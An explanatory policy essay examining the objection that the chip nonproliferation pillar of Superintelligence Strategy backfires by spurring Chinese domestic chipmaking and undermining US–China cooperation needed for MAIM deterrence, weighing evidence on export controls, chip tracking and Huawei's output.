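# The export-control backfire objection to Superintelligence Strategy

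## What Superintelligence Strategy proposes and what the objection says

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security and artificial intelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper discusses superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and what governments should do about the prospect that a rival might get it first.

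In Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the United States and China to hold each other back from a reckless race. They also want governments to track AI chips closely and restrict who gets them. According to the export-control backfire objection, such restrictions push China to make its own chips and damage the relations that mutual restraint depends on.

The strategy has three pillars, which the Center for AI Safety summarizes in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Deterrence is for rival states. Nonproliferation is for rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups, rogue states and anyone else deterrence might not restrain. It has three branches: compute security (controlling chips), information security (protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft) and AI security (safeguards that stop a model from helping with an attack). Competitiveness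 covers what a country does to stay strong, from using AI in its military to building chip factories at home. Domestic factories would protect the United States if China invaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Chinese planners can make the same case for building factories in China.

### How MAIM works

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. It argues that if a government learns a rival is close to superintelligence, it has a reason to stop the project before completion, because it does badly whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a military lead that no other country can answer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this lead to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, in a passage that Mazarr quotes in *Promoting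 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. If the rival loses control, the system may endanger every country.

It also has ways to do so, ranging from covert interference to open physical damage. The paper arranges them as a ladder, from quiet and narrow actions to broad and visible ones, and a target can back down at each rung. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classes the core of the scheme as deterrence by denial. The threat works because the leaders of the racing state expect their project to fail, whereas deterrence by punishment would work because they expect to suffer afterwards even if it succeeded. Washington and Beijing each deter the other, and if each believes the other would act, neither makes the attempt.

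Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this the default regime because it needs no treaty or announced policy. A state that fears for its survival and can reach a rival's AI infrastructure already has the motive and the means. They do not think the default is safe on its own. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage, and they rest their hopes on "the right set of stabilizing measures". The newsletter's examples include clear protocols for escalation, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities so that an attack on one does not grow into a wider war. The objection starts from the fact that a government can choose where to build a data centre by itself but needs other governments to agree to a protocol.

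### Compute security

None of this applies to a terrorist group with no data centre to lose. For such groups, the paper borrows governments' approach to weapons of mass destruction, which is to keep the ingredients out of reach. Compute means processing power, and compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them out of unauthorised hands.

Superintelligence Strategy proposes that governments treat high-end chips roughly as they treat enriched uranium. Bombs require enriched uranium, and advanced AI requires high-end chips. Few countries can produce either, and inspectors can count both, whereas software can be copied in minutes. Under the proposal, exporters would need licences, officials would record who holds which chips as they are resold or moved, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against those records. Smugglers would face stiffer penalties.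 The paper also proposes adding features to the chips' firmware, the low-level software built into them. The important one here is location verification, which would let a regulator confirm roughly where a chip is and notice if one licensed for Singapore was somewhere else.

The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls nonproliferation a "deeply ordinary and obviously wise policy" and points out that the United States already controls exports of AI chips. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks the uranium comparison fails over time because the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability drops steeply once somebody has reached it. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. In her version of the analogy, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking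 until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Understanding the objection requires distinguishing two kinds of export control. Chip controls cover finished AI chips, and equipment controls cover the machines, parts and software needed to make chips. The compute security measures above concern finished chips, but American policy towards China uses both kinds of control, which may have opposite effects on China's chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, but equipment controls make those chips harder to manufacture.

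The American controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking items. The Bureau revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and again in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. The Bureau loosened policy in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, up to half the volume shipped to American users, but still presume against approving anything stronger. Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a rule described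 in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, took effect. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally scraps most of the Diffusion Rule.

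### The objection in five premises

The argument against the pillar runs as follows.

1. The nonproliferation pillar, put into practice, would restrict China's access to AI chips.
2. Restriction speeds up the growth of China's own chip industry.
3. The United States cannot track the chips that China makes for itself, and cannot gain leverage by withholding them.
4. Restriction deepens the hostility between the two governments.
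5. MAIM is stable only if China cooperates.

The objection's conclusion is that the pillar backfires. A control backfires if it leaves the country that imposes it worse off, judged by the control's aim, than it would have been without the control. High costs to American chip companies and frequent smuggling don't by themselves meet this definition. Premise 2 is also harder to establish than it looks, because China might have built up its chip industry without the controls.

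Premises 1, 2 and 3 form a complete argument without the other two, referred to here as the chipmaking route. Licences, records and location checks apply to a chip because a company under American jurisdiction designed or sold it, or because American technology went into it. A chip that a Chinese company designs and makes with Chinese tools needs no American licence and appears in no American record. If controls cause more of these chips to be made, and sooner, the United States knows less about where the world's compute is, which defeats the purpose of compute security. It also loses a bargaining tool, because a threat to cut off supply has little effect on a buyer with another supplier.

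This route first damages the nonproliferation pillar. The argument extends to deterrence only if a government that cannot see where its rival's chips are will find it harder to judge how far the rival's projects have progressed.

The hostility route uses premises 1, 4 and 5 and bears directly on deterrence. Chinese leaders who see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down have less reason to admit inspectors, agree on escalation protocols, or believe an American assurance that chip tracking is aimed only at terrorists. If MAIM needs this cooperation and trust, then the United States has weakened deterrence, one pillar of the strategy, by pursuing another.

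The critic needs only one of the two routes to hold. If export controls had done nothing for Chinese chipmaking, Chinese officials could still resent them just as much, and the hostility route would stand. If the two governments got on well despite the controls, any extra factories built because of them would still be making chips that the United States couldn't track. If the controls work and keep Chinese manufacturers far behind, that weakens the chipmaking route but may well add to the resentment behind the hostility route.

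Premise 1 is the exception, because both routes start from it. Recording who holds chips is different from refusing to sell them. If a defender could show that, for China, the pillar requires only a register of chip holders, that would answer the whole objection.

### Who makes the objection

None of the paper's best-known critics makes this argument in full. Most of them criticise MAIM. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and fears a hair-trigger standoff over ambiguous intelligence. He proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and his objection does not involve export controls. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the case for MAIM as three claims and examines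 the grounds for each. MIRI mainly objects to the red lines, the points at which sabotage would begin, because a foreign government could hardly observe progress towards automated AI research closely enough to act in time. It suggests drawing the lines earlier, for example when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. Where chips are would then matter more to deterrence, so MIRI's proposal, if anything, makes the chipmaking route more important.

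Toner does attack the nonproliferation pillar by name, but on the grounds that it would become invasive and useless as capabilities get cheaper. She is closer to the paper's side of this dispute on two points. First, she reads the pillar as "purely about preventing malicious actors" from getting dangerous AI, and thinks the paper deals with great-power rivalry elsewhere. If she is right, this casts doubt on premise 1. Second, she finds export controls much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the very largest computing clusters, and thinks the firmware features might one day help verify agreements between the United States and China.

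The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay against American chip policy, comes closest to making the whole objection. It grants that the early advocates of controlling compute may have been right to worry about terrorists, but argues that Washington made a mistake when it applied the idea to China. The essay addresses both routes. On chipmaking, it cites Huawei's effort to rebuild China's entire semiconductor supply chain, but mainly to show that China is hard to slow down, which is a weaker claim than that the controls speed China up. It covers hostility more fully. China answered the controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, and the essay argues that American policy has blocked any international regime for AI safety, because none can work without China.

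Yet the cooperation this author wants is a shared set of rules for advanced AI, which MAIM is not. The author does discuss the possibility that one power might attack the other's data centres to stop it from getting ahead, but sees it as a danger that chip controls and talk of a race have made more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the same possibility keeps both sides in check.

The rest of the objection comes from critics of export controls in general. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* warns that continued controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the Chinese market and "allow increasingly capable Chinese chips to take their place". This is close to premise 2, but the Brookings case for looser controls depends on superintelligence being some way off, an assumption that anyone persuaded by *Superintelligence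 Strategy* is likely to reject.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 ask whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors, the same problem the nonproliferation pillar addresses. If the two countries can work on this problem together, then hostility would have to come much more from the pillar's means, above all withholding chips, than from its goal.

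The objection applies the general case against export controls to Superintelligence Strategy. The full argument suits a fairly unusual critic, one who takes the paper's account of deterrence seriously but concludes that the paper's own support for chip controls puts deterrence at risk. Critics who think MAIM is hopeless don't need premise 5, and those who oppose chip controls for commercial reasons can make their case without MAIM.

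## Tracking chips and denying them to China

Both routes of the objection depend on premise 1, that the nonproliferation pillar would restrict China's access to AI chips. Hendrycks has more or less denied this premise. When he announced the paper online in March 2025, he distinguished between keeping compute from terrorists and keeping it from powerful states. He wrote that the paper concentrates on rogue states and non-state actors, though he called keeping compute from powerful states "worth considering".

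His reply depends on the difference between tracking, which records who holds chips, and denial, which stops a state from obtaining them. American officials could in principle know the location of every Nvidia chip in Shanghai without having kept any out of China.

### What the paper says about China

Much of the text of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supports Hendrycks. It defines rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", and China is neither. Its appendix proposes measuring compute security by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown, so a chip in a known Chinese data centre counts as a success. The paper also advises superpowers to compete over things like chip production and drones "rather than try to be the only state with capable AIs".

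Superintelligence Strategy's advice on information security also suggests that it doesn't insist on keeping chips out of China. It says that AI companies should protect model weights from well-funded terrorists, but that protecting them from the best state spies is implausible, partly because the attempt would drive Chinese researchers out of American companies. Tolerating the theft of weights by Chinese spies while insisting on denying China the chips would be a little odd, though not incoherent, since stolen weights are of limited use without chips to run them on.

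Other passages in the April 2025 version are harder to reconcile with the reply. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates smuggling with a hypothetical facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. It dismisses a "hands-off" strategy whose supporters would sell chips to anyone who can pay, "including adversaries". A diagram of the competitiveness pillar lists export controls next to domestic manufacturing as a way to guarantee access to chips. The discussion of chip factories ends by introducing a "restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next topic is visas for AI scientists, so the sentence looks like a leftover from a passage that was cut or moved.

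Superintelligence Strategy says in its compute security chapter that nonproliferation means controlling AI chips "and the components used to manufacture them". This is probably the most telling passage, because terrorists don't build chip factories and small pariah states can't build advanced ones. Controls on the inputs to chipmaking therefore mostly affect countries with a serious chip industry, and among America's rivals that means China.

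*Superintelligence Strategy* never says whether China may have advanced chips. Even its Singapore example could simply describe a breach of existing law. An early critical essay, *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*, asks whether the strategy would lift the restrictions on China or have China help control chips that it isn't allowed to buy.

Premise 1 also concerns what the pillar would do, whatever its purpose. Where American law forbids a sale, officials enforce the ban by tracking chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. A working tracking system would have stopped many of them, even if its designers had thought only about terrorists. So tracking avoids reducing China's supply only to the extent that Washington permits the sales.

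### What its backers have asked for since

Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks said in a podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025) that the United States and China can coordinate on keeping AI chips from rogue actors, because spreading dangerous capabilities serves neither country. He also said that chips are America's main advantage and that the two countries are roughly level on most other things. He made this second point while arguing for factories outside Taiwan, not for denying chips to China, but anyone who accepts it has a reason unrelated to terrorism to withhold chips from China.

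The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has been less ambiguous. As soon as the paper appeared, the Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* called on policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Twelve days later, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* turned the paper's nonproliferation pillar into requests to the White House for robust export controls, a licensing regime and mandatory location verification. It still gave rogue actors as the example of the wrong hands.

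By September 2025, the example had changed to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* compares selling China chips that threaten American forces to selling it F-35 fighters, and argues that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American companies. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips. When the Action Fund formally endorsed the bill in March 2026, it cited smuggling to China as the reason and did not mention terrorists.

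The bill has wide support in Congress. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in 2026. In January the same committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write the ban on selling China the most advanced chips into law and add conditions to sales of weaker ones. Congress has been less willing to override the White House. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Lawfare reports that it passed the Senate, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

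The Action Fund is the organisation working hardest to put the pillar into law, and it wants tracking largely to make denial work, so Premise 1 holds for the pillar as its backers are pursuing it. The Action Fund does not speak for Schmidt or Wang, however, and as an advocacy group it may stress China because that persuades Congress. Premise 1 doesn't hold for every version of the pillar that the paper's reasoning would allow, and a defender could escape the objection by giving up on denying chips to China and keeping the register.

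### The chips that China makes

That register would have a large gap. The Chip Security Act, as Reuters (2025) described it when it was introduced, would require chipmakers such as Nvidia to build location technology into their chips before exporting them. Huawei has no such duty when it sells a chip to a data centre in Shenzhen, so any tracking of that chip would be China's.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect satellites to spot undeclared data centres easily, and American spies may learn more. A satellite image can show that a building uses a lot of power, but it can't show how many chips are inside or whether a crate of them left last week. The first half of premise 3, that the United States can't track these chips, is therefore right if "track" means what it does in Superintelligence Strategy.

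The second half of the objection, that the United States can't gain leverage by withholding chips from a country that makes its own, depends on how much of its supply that country makes. The Action Fund claimed in September 2025 that China relied on the West for over 90% of its AI compute. Threatening to cut off supply still gives the United States some leverage over a country that dependent.

Superintelligence Strategy responds to the gap in the register by arguing that China has its own reasons to guard its chips. It cites the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons and dangerous materials in the former Soviet Union, because a stolen bomb would have threatened Americans and Russians alike. It argues that if Washington treats advanced chips like fissile material, this may similarly encourage Beijing to do so.

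This argument is fairly persuasive for terrorism. Even if China dislikes the United States, it can want to keep its chips away from people who might build a bioweapon, and it can guard them without telling Washington where they are. On this view, the gaps in the American register matter much less than premise 3 suggests, because China is competently tracking the missing chips.

The history of Nunn–Lugar supports this, but it also shows a limit. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, as relations collapsed over Ukraine. Russia still had every reason to guard its uranium, but the United States lost much of its access to the sites and its knowledge of how well Russia was guarding them. A country can secure its material out of self-interest without keeping a rival informed, and the objection is partly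 about information.

Cooperation was also easier then than it is now. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and the United States was offering it. Washington helped dismantle weapons that Russia had agreed to give up and protect what Russia kept, and it wasn't trying to deny Russia nuclear material altogether. The equivalent for chips would be for the United States to help China guard a stock of chips that Washington accepts China should have, which is hard to offer while trying to keep that stock small.

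Chips also differ from uranium in ways that make guarding them less effective. No government lets its companies sell weapons-grade uranium, but a Chinese chipmaker that could meet demand at home would want to export. Customers can also rent chips over the internet from another continent, so a terrorist could use the chips in a well-guarded data centre. China would have to check buyers and users as well as guarding data centres.

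China is a treaty ally of North Korea and a major trading partner of Iran, and it may not see either pariah state as the kind of rogue Hendrycks has in mind. In the podcast interview, Frazier asked whether China might let militants obtain advanced AI in order to draw the United States into a Middle Eastern war. Hendrycks thought this unlikely because China would itself be vulnerable to bioweapons and because it is hard to share one dangerous capability without sharing others, though he said the answer could depend on the capability. This is a reasonable guess about militants, but it doesn't settle whether Beijing would refuse chips to a friendly government.

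### Nvidia's summons

China has already reacted to the idea of tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and soon afterwards publicly opposed kill switches of any kind. Over the following weeks Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told the biggest technology firms to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

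The timing suggests that China objects to tracking as well as denial. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April but agreed to allow them again about two weeks before the summons, so China's regulator was complaining about the prospect of tracking at a time when the chips were being offered.

The complaint may have been a pretext, since a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips can use a security scare about American ones. The episode doesn't show how much of the alarm was sincere, but the alarm had some basis. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes chips that disable their main functions after crossing an unauthorised border, and chips that stop working unless the supplier renews their permission. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* backs geofencing that would make chips "unusable" in unauthorised countries. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*,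 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a second phase of the Chip Security Act in which officials would study features such as throttling a chip's performance and could later require them.

The bill's supporters have since tried to distinguish location checks from remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from December 2025, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, and says the Action Fund doesn't want kill switches either. The method it favours times a signal between a chip and a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply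 arrive sooner than physics allows. The Action Fund says that with several servers, the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. The method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing and can't switch it off.

Those are real safeguards, but a Chinese buyer would still have to trust an American company's software and accept that the company would tell American officials if it found credible evidence of diversion. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly argues that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but that a government mandate makes American technology look government-controlled to buyers in general.

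### Selling chips on condition of verification

Tracking without denial would mean selling chips to China on condition that the chips' locations are regularly verified. This would suit the paper's stated purpose fairly well. A location check on a chip sold to a company in Shanghai can show that nobody has shipped it on to North Korea, though not whether the Chinese army is using it.

Washington has moved toward this idea but hasn't adopted it. According to IBTimes UK, its conditions for selling China the H200 include testing by an outside laboratory, adequate security procedures at the customer and a ban on military use, but not location verification. Companies that sell tracking technology say tracking would bring faster export approvals and access to more markets, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), though they would profit from a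 mandate. The Action Fund also argues that verification would allow more exports, but to "trusted partners", and it counts the loss of China's smuggling pipeline among the benefits.

A bargain with China would require Congress to accept larger chip sales to a country that many of its members want to cut off, and Beijing to accept location verification, which its regulator treated as a threat in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja include location verification among the measures that rival states could adopt together. They concede that states won't rush into it "without a strong cause", but they expect fear of sabotage to provide one.

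Until it does, the condition's effectiveness depends on how much Chinese buyers want the chip. A company in Shanghai may accept tracking to get American chips if they are much better than Huawei's. But if Huawei's are nearly as good and Huawei can make enough of them, the company can buy those instead, without giving Washington any information.

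## The effect of export controls on Chinese chipmaking

According to premise 2, American controls are speeding up progress at Huawei and its suppliers, which determines how soon Chinese buyers can do without American chips. The growth of China's chip industry since 2022 doesn't prove this, since it might have happened anyway. Nor is it enough to refute the premise that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, because Huawei might be even further behind without the controls.

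### A protected market and restricted tools

Chip controls help Huawei by keeping out its main competitor. Nvidia used to dominate the Chinese market because its chips were better and because Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that can't count on getting Nvidia's chips has to consider Huawei's, which brings Huawei revenue and customers who find the faults in its products. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A customer who can get Nvidia's chips has little reason to try Huawei's again, but one who can't has to keep trying, and Huawei's software gets better as a result.

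Equipment controls constrain Huawei by limiting what its suppliers can make. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print much finer patterns than older machines can. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never delivered one to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that print a layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

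Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is another difficulty. Defects land roughly at random, so a large chip is more likely to contain one, and AI chips are large. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate giving a 70% yield for a certain small phone chip would give only a 12% yield for chips near the maximum printable size. This is probably why Huawei made the two processors in its current chip, the Ascend 950, about 40% smaller than those in the earlier 910C.

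Memory is currently the tightest constraint. AI chips need a constant supply of data, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with thousands of connections, beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market, and American rules from December 2024 ban sales to China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the ban, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. SMIC's factories are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month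 in 2026, and estimated that a third of that would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors.

Equipment controls also protect a market for Chinese toolmakers. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a study by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, reports that from mid-2024 to early 2026, sales in China by the five leading foreign toolmakers shrank by about 3% a year, while sales by the top five Chinese ones grew by 36% a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market. After Washington blacklisted the Chinese memory maker YMTC in 2022, YMTC turned to local suppliers, which now reportedly provide more than half of its tools. It has since recovered to 13% of the world market for flash storage chips. This looks like a case of a control speeding up China's switch to domestic tools. But YMTC's products depend much less than AI processors do on lithography,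 where Chinese toolmakers are weakest.

### Money, chips, quality and computing power

People arguing about whether the controls work tend to mix up four things: investment in Chinese chipmaking, the number of chips made, the quality of each chip, and China's total computing power, including what foreign chips provide.

Investment in Chinese chipmaking is rising quickly. Rhodium Group puts the latest of China's national chip funds at $47.5 billion. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders already received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

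Estimates of Huawei's chip output for 2025 vary widely. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview from that year, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thought the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was about right and took a press report to imply 300,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, compared with 4.5 million for Nvidia. For 2026, it estimates 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia.

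Epoch AI reached the 2026 figure by adding up Huawei's possible sources of memory. Only about 240,000 of the chips would use Chinese HBM, and if Downing is right, even that may be too high. Another 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory that China can make. The remaining 510,000 or so would depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled. Many of the 2025 chips also contained processors that TSMC had made for a shell company, so Huawei's output so far overstates what China could make by itself.

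Huawei's best Ascend chip has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as powerful as the Ascend by published specifications, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives a similar figure for 2027, based on the companies' published plans.

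Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) reported that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, was due in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of the 960 forward by nine months, while admitting that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. The earlier date helps Huawei, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same process as the 950.

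The computing power each company adds is the number of chips it makes multiplied by their quality. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic performance. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

China has more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. His written testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), puts this at about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries.

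It is unclear how much Chinese developers can do with Chinese chips alone. Brookings reports that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, relies entirely on them. But according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. The article doesn't describe these signs. Both reports can be true only if GLM-5 is not a leading model or if Zhipu uses Chinese chips to run it but not to train it. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests that training a model on Chinese chips is harder than running one.

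### The case for backfire and the reply

Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate donors, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that export controls have backfired. He says that companies won't build billion-dollar businesses on chips that the next administration might ban, so Chinese companies have invested in alternatives they can control, and that Huawei has gained the most. He grants that the controls have caused delays and forced companies to accept worse technology, but he worries that China will end up with a chip industry that no longer needs the United States.

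Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, likewise said in September 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that he claimed a year later that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. The claim is plausible, since Ascend sales of $12 billion a year would average $3 billion a quarter, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed data centre products to China in the quarter to late October. But Xu has an obvious interest in telling Washington that its controls have failed, and Huawei can lead the Chinese market while that market is still badly short of chips.

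McGuire replies that chip production should be judged by quality multiplied by quantity. SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, so Huawei has to compensate by producing more chips. He calculates that it would have needed about 200 million to match Nvidia in 2027. He accepts that China has been very good at building its own versions of foreign industries, but says chipmaking is the hardest case because China can't buy the tools. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to push it. He expects looser controls to subsidise China's chip industry rather than prevent it.

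McGuire shows that the controls have kept China well behind, which is good evidence that Huawei is not about to overtake Nvidia. But the chipmaking route requires only that China make more chips with the controls than it would have made without them, and 880,000 H100-equivalents a year could meet that condition even at 4% of Nvidia's output. Castro compares the Chinese industry now with the industry five years ago, but he needs to compare it with what the industry would be now if it had never faced controls.

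### What China would have done without controls

Some of the growth would have happened anyway. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that China heavily subsidises chipmaking. Older types of chip give a rough idea of what subsidies and demand can do, because American controls mostly don't cover them. Rhodium Group puts China's share of world production of these chips at about 17% in 2015, 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Washington chose to restrict the products that China would find hardest to make. A proper causal study would need to compare companies affected by the controls with similar unaffected companies, before and after the controls took effect.

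McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and had TSMC make it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the new one was substantially worse. Without controls, Huawei would probably be selling better chips than it does now and having them made in Taiwan. SMIC would have had less work and less practice. The controls seem to have set back Chinese chip design while moving the manufacturing to China, where the United States can't track it.

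Beijing's response to the H200 shows that it doesn't need American controls to protect Huawei. Trump agreed to allow sales of the chip in December 2025, but Feith reports that China had received none as of April 2026. Some sales followed, but by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, even though Chinese technology companies wanted them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so the stored chips amounted to about two thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan.

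This weakens the case for loosening controls now, because Beijing may still protect Huawei by refusing the chips. It is weaker evidence on whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, since Beijing tolerated Nvidia's dominance of the Chinese market for years before 2022. Castro could fairly reply that Chinese officials learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers, and won't forget this just because Washington has changed its policy on one chip.

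The controls have probably increased investment in Chinese chipmaking and demand for Chinese chips and tools, and they have very probably made Chinese AI chips worse. Their effect on the number of AI chips China makes is less certain, because chip controls raised demand while equipment controls and the HBM ban limited supply. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger against chip controls alone than against the combination the United States uses.

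### An invented example

Controls can delay China and still leave it with more chips that the United States can't track. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that without controls China imports 100 units of computing power in the first year and makes 10, and that imports then grow by 30% a year and domestic output by 40%. With controls, imports stay at 20 units a year, while domestic output starts at 15 and grows by 80% a year.

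| Year | Total supply without controls | Total supply with controls | Domestic output without controls | Domestic output with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 247 | 107 | 27 | 87 |
| 6 | 558 | 530 | 75 | 510 |
| 7 | 733 | 938 | 105 | 918 |

With export controls, China gets fewer chips each year through year 6 than it would without them, and more from year 7. But its domestic output is higher with controls from the start, and more than three times as high by year 3. An official who wants China to have less computing power would call the first six years a success, but the controls would have made it harder all along for officials to know where China's chips are.

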